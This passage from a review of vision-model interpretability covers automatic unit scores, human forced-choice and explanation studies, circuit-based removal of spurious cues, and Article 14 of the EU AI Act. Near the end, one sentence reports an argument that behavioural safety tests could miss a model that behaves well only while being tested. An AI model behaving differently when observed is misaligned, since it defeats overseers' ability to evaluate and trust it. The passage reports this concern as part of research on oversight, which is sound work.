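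Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an interpretability index based on the idea that a unit is easy to interpret if the images that activate it most look alike. The index is the average similarity between pairs of the unit's top five images. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the activity each one causes in the layers of a separate network.

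To check their similarity measure against people, Klindt and colleagues simulated the forced-choice task. Their program chose whichever test image was closer to its nearest reference image. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human choices reached 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet-50. It matched people less well in later layers, which are most likely to contain detectors for objects and their parts.

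Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, got much closer to human scores. They used DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers had adjusted to match people's judgements. For each test image, a program calculates Δ, the average similarity to the strongly activating references minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The probability of a correct choice is then

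p = σ( α (Δ₊ − Δ₋) )

where Δ₊ belongs to the strongly activating test image and Δ₋ to the weakly activating one. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α sets how quickly the probability changes. If Δ₊ is 0.4 and Δ₋ is −0.2, the difference is positive, so p is above one half. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

The method's scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores for individual units. Each human score rests on only about 30 answers, so even a perfect prediction of people's true accuracy would reach only about 0.82. The researchers then used the method to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring units in two networks, excluding units that people had already tested. In a new experiment, 236 participants found the high-scoring units easy and the low-scoring ones hard.

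The method made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which used a separate toolkit for inspecting networks, reports a partly different pattern, in which vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually had less interpretable units. The toolkit's measures of how clear and how similar a unit's images look often did better than the participants in its user studies.

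The Machine Interpretability Score predicts which units people will find easy by comparing whole images, without an explanation of any unit. So people could probably answer most of the questions from overall resemblance too. Because the score depends only on the images, it would be the same for a unit for fur and a unit for dogs if their strongest and weakest images were the same.

### Automatic scores for sparse features

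The automatic measures used to score the features that sparse autoencoders find disagree with each other. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several of these measures on 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset. Some measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the network's activations or how few features it used. Another, the monosemanticity score, measured how similar the images that most activated a feature were to one another.

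They added a score based on captions. A program cuts each image into a 4 by 4 grid and describes every square in words. A language model receives the descriptions for five images that strongly activate the feature, along with the feature's activation in each square, and proposes what the feature detects. It then predicts the activations in ten other images from their descriptions. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations.

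The caption score and the monosemanticity score did not agree, and neither correlated strongly with any other measure. In one comparison, a network's original units had higher monosemanticity scores than the autoencoder's features but lower caption scores. Someone who used only the monosemanticity score would therefore conclude that the autoencoder had made the network harder to interpret, which is the opposite of what they would conclude from the caption score.

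Chiaburu and colleagues checked the caption score against people in a small study. Sixteen participants studied two features and predicted the features' activations in new images. Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the true agreement could be close or almost absent. The language model did better than the average participant on both features.

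The two features came from a network processing photographs of birds. One responded to branches and the other to water, and most participants identified both correctly. Both features detect a bird's surroundings, so a high score for either doesn't show whether the network assembles a bird from its parts. The caption method would also have trouble with a feature that depended on how parts are arranged, because each description covers one square of the image.

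*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes regularities in evaluation data that can inflate automatic scores for explanations of language models. Anyone who adapts such scoring methods to images would need to check for the same problem.

### Why people are still needed

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested a new way of synthesising images for sparse features by asking raters whether the images looked clear, which is easier than asking them to predict what activates a feature. Four people and two AI models rated images for 100 features without knowing which method had produced them, and all six preferred the new method. This shows that the images seem to have a clear common theme, but raters could agree on that theme and still be wrong about what activates the feature.

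The main argument for the forced-choice experiments is that a prediction can turn out to be wrong. They revealed two facts that researchers would not have learned by only looking at the images. Feature visualizations had been the standard way to name units for years before Borowski and colleagues found that ordinary photographs worked better. The occlusion experiment then showed that neither kind of image helped people much in finding the part that mattered.

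The automatic scores also depend on human data. DreamSim's developers fitted it to human judgements, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used a small part of the 2023 data to set α. They confirmed that their score works for ordinary photographs, but that does not show it would work for altered ones. A car with its wheels on top still looks much like a normal car, so a program that compares overall appearance might predict a strong response where a person who understood the circuit would predict a weak one.

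Researchers could survey a network with automatic scores and test with people only the few units on which a claim about parts depends. By the estimate for GoogLeNet, each answer costs about 12 cents, so 400 answers about the car unit would cost around $50. If each answer concerned a different pair of images, a score of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

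## What circuit findings can do for human oversight

Someone who supervises a classifier cares more about its labels than about any one unit, and may need to predict when the classifier will fail, judge whether a particular label is right, or correct the model. None of these tasks strictly requires the network to build objects from parts as people do, but each requires different information from a circuit description.

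To predict a network's failures, a supervisor needs a description of it that also holds for images unlike those used to derive the description. Someone who knows that a network recognises cows mostly by grass can predict that it will miss a cow on a beach. An accurate description is enough for this, even when the network's rule isn't human-like. Predicting failures would take less effort if the network used human-like parts, because people could then anticipate many mistakes from their own experience.

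To judge a model's label for a single image, a supervisor has to know what in the image produced it and whether that was good evidence. Parts that people recognize help most, since anyone can look for a wheel or a beak. They aren't essential, though, because stripes are good evidence of a zebra even when its outline is hidden.

To correct a model, a person has to find the unwanted cue and remove it without damaging much else. They need to describe that cue correctly, but they don't need to understand the rest of the circuit.

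### Learning to predict a classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured how well heatmaps help people predict a classifier's labels. A heatmap marks the regions of an image that most affected the label. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with the classifier's labels and heatmaps, then predicted its labels for seven new photographs without heatmaps. Some groups instead saw the labeled photographs without heatmaps, and others saw them with an uninformative map that only marked eye-catching regions.

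The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of 723. One task used an InceptionV1 that told huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. Another used leaves with similar outlines from two plant families, and the third used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the dog and fox tasks, half of the classifier's labels were wrong, so participants couldn't do well just by naming the animal. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the final test for some of the methods.

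| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Uninformative map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Saliency | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points when the classifier relied on the background, but none of the six methods reliably helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is. A bright patch on a fox's ear could mean that the ear's shape, colour or fur mattered. In their data, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked alike. Three tasks are weak support for this explanation, but it is a reason to try circuits, whose features can distinguish a pointed outline from red fur.

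The heatmaps that scored best on faithfulness were not the most useful, and may even have been less useful than others. The researchers measured faithfulness by deleting the highlighted pixels and recording how far the classifier's score fell. Faithfulness is measured differently for circuits, but a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour well could be just as hard for a supervisor to use.

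### Judging a single label

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell right labels from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. Most used photographs of birds without the species names, so that people had to rely on the explanations. Some explanations were heatmaps from Grad-CAM and BagNet. Others were image matches from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with small patches stored from training.

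When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they accepted 66 to 76 per cent of the correct predictions, depending on the method, and 54 to 67 per cent of the wrong ones.

In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels and chose the one they thought was right. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71 per cent of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26 per cent when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. The explanations therefore didn't help participants in the cases where a supervisor would most need them.

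Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said that for low-risk uses they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate, and for high-risk uses, 10.9 points.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match and did not follow the steps the classifiers take to reach a label. This is a fair criticism of the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because pilot participants found the originals overwhelming. ProtoTree has 511 decision points, and many circuits have more connections than that, so anyone who shows circuits to supervisors will also have to decide how much to simplify them.

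More recent studies are somewhat more encouraging. Tomczyk and colleagues showed people explanations from their classifier, which scores isolated parts of birds. Participants' confidence averaged 2.95 on a four-point scale when they answered correctly and 2.32 when they answered wrongly, so they had some sense of when they might be mistaken.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottleneck models in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Such a model might score a photograph of skin for named concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", then compute its label from those scores alone. A person can change a score and see whether the label changes.

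In one study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from such a network. The table shows how often they chose the right move.

| Advice | Accurate network (per cent) | Less accurate network (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Suggested move and concept scores | 91.0 | 81.4 |

Seeing the concepts helped, though the combined result only just reached statistical significance. Being able to change the scores brought no clear further gain.

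In the other study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each examined ten photographs. The network labelled 70 per cent of the photographs correctly. Participants agreed with its original label 82 per cent of the time when they left its concept scores alone, and 66 per cent of the time when they changed a score. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing scores helps people decide how far to trust a network. But people are also more likely to change a score when they already doubt the label, and the study is too small to separate the two explanations.

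### What people read into the word "wheel"

A supervisor who reads "wheel" in a circuit diagram may assume that the feature responds to everything a person would call a wheel, including one seen at an angle or half buried in snow. If the feature instead detects dark rings on a pale background, it may miss the buried wheel and respond to a lifebuoy. Nobody would question the name because it fits most photographs of cars, but it leads to wrong predictions in unusual conditions.

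*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists bias in human labelling among the main limitations of mechanistic interpretability. It warns that an internal variable may match its label only partially. One case is the "landing gear" feature that Sharma found, whose strongest examples were all Boeing 737s. In the forced-choice experiments, people also predicted a unit's strongest responses much better than its moderate ones.

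HIVE measured the mismatch directly by asking participants to rate how similar each region of a photograph was to the stored patch that ProtoTree had compared it with. Their ratings correlated at only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. A supervisor who read a match as "this bird has the same kind of beak" would often see a resemblance where ProtoTree's score was low, or little resemblance where it was high.

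Even an accurate name for a feature doesn't show how a network uses it. When Furby and colleagues' participants changed concept scores, the scores usually became more accurate, but the network's labels mostly did not. In the dermatology study, only 14 of the 93 changes altered the label. This is partly because about half of the changes were exploratory rather than attempts to fix an error, but Furby and colleagues also conclude that the networks weighted the concepts differently from people. A correction that a doctor considers decisive might therefore have almost no effect on the network's label.

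Researchers could use existing study designs to test how familiar feature names affect supervisors. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants see a railway scene that the system has classified, the system's decision, and five images that the system is supposed to treat as similar. The instructions warn that these five images may be too similar to the original or too different. The same design could show whether people notice that a "wheel" feature responds only to wheels seen from the side.

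*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies the accuracy of the explanations people see. Participants learn to predict how a simulated classifier labels graphs of changing values, using heatmaps that overlap the region that determines the label by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. An experiment with circuits could replace some correct names with plausible wrong ones and measure how much worse people's predictions become.

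In the meantime, a more cautious label would help, such as "dark ring low in the image, tested on side views of cars." It is clumsy, but it shows the limits of the evidence.

### Removing graffiti from "freight car"

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* shows how a person can use a circuit to correct a classifier. The researchers chose seven ImageNet categories already known for misleading cues that appear alongside the object, such as graffiti on freight cars.

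For each category, the researchers traced a circuit from one photograph that contained the companion cue, keeping the three most important features in each layer. A person then looked at the patches and photographs that most activated each feature. In the freight car circuit, the researchers suppressed the graffiti feature and left the rest of the network unchanged. In the other categories, they suppressed features for bird feeders (hummingbird), eucalyptus (koala), water jets (fireboat), labels (hard disc), houses or a river (gondola) and tennis courts or players (racket).

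They then measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet and how well its scores separated photographs showing the object itself from photographs showing only the companion cue. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a random photograph of the object scores higher than a random photograph of only the cue.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
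| One feature suppressed per category | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Before the correction, a photograph of the companion cue alone outscored one of the real object in 14.6 per cent of pairs. The correction reduced that share by about a third, to 9.6 per cent. SpuFix, which Neuhaus and colleagues developed, did slightly better without tracing a circuit. However, it analyses every training photograph in a category, whereas the circuit method used just one.

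Tracing a circuit takes a few seconds on a single graphics card, but someone must first train an autoencoder for every layer, which takes more computing. With three features in each of 11 layers, a person has about 33 features to interpret for each category.

The very small loss of accuracy is an average over 1,000 categories. The seven corrected categories make up only 0.7 per cent of the photographs, so their accuracy could fall by as much as 14 points while overall accuracy fell by 0.001 (0.1 points). A supervisor would want to see separate figures for the corrected categories and for any others, such as tennis balls, that might share the suppressed features.

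The test also started with categories that had a known problem. It shows that a person can find and remove a misleading cue when one exists, but not how often people would overlook an unfamiliar cue or remove a useful one by mistake. Whether a cue is misleading can also depend on what the model is used for. Water jets are reasonable evidence for a fireboat in a photograph of a distant fire, but not in a photograph of a fountain.

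To make this correction, the researchers only had to identify the graffiti feature correctly and check that suppressing it had the intended effect. The network didn't have to recognise freight cars as people do. Its circuit includes features for wheels and a container, but the researchers didn't need to know whether the wheels had to be underneath the container.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

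The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk based on their use. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). The table matches each ability with circuit evidence that could support it.

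| What the overseer must be able to do | Circuit evidence that could help |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies | A list of the cues the network relies on, with its error rate when each cue is missing or misleading |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | None directly |
| Interpret the output correctly | The main features behind a label, with a test of whether suppressing them changes it |
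| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A warning when a label depends mainly on a known shortcut |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | None needed |

Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example. It doesn't require a circuit or a network that uses human-like parts. A circuit that stays the same when one photograph in its source set changes would be better for documentation than an unstable one, but stability doesn't show that people have named the circuit's features correctly.

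The requirement about over-reliance is a reason for caution, because a circuit diagram that a provider adds to help overseers interpret a label could also make them less sceptical of it. HIVE's participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions when each came with an explanation. Testing the diagram with overseers on cases where the system is wrong would show whether it has this effect.

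*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. A network that detects disease in chest X-rays would usually come under the second date as a medical device.

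Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Oversight under Article 14 is meant especially for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that those requirements include accuracy and robustness. A provider would therefore normally have tested the system's behaviour before anyone considered what a circuit could add.

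### Circuits or more test photographs?

Tests on altered or unfamiliar photographs directly measure how often a model fails. A warehouse operator who wants to know whether a classifier works under the warehouse's lights can photograph the goods there and count the classifier's mistakes. If it makes none on 300 representative photographs, its true error rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This test doesn't require a circuit, and none of the circuits described so far would give that figure.

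Software can also do much of this testing. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes and runs experiments on a classifier. The agent lists possible biases, such as reliance on setting, lighting or a companion object, then revises the list based on the classifier's scores. Even for the graffiti correction, researchers used a behavioural test, judging its success by the network's scores for new photographs.

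The argument for circuits is that tests can miss conditions nobody thought to include. If a cue that causes errors appears in one photograph out of 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 random photographs to have a 95 per cent chance of including it even once. Barez and colleagues, writing about AI systems in general, argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that behaves well only while being tested. They also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can catch such failures.

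Most automatic circuit methods don't solve the problem of rare cues either. The residual replacement model traces the features that matter in a particular photograph, so a cue missing from the photograph will usually be missing from the circuit too. As in a behavioural test, someone first has to choose a photograph that contains the cue.

By reading a circuit's weights, researchers can predict how a unit will respond to images they don't have. The car unit in InceptionV1 has negative weights for wheels in the upper part of its receptive field, so an overturned car should excite it less than an upright one. The weights don't show how often the whole network would mislabel overturned cars, but a supervisor can use the prediction to decide which photographs to collect next, then measure the network's error rate on them.
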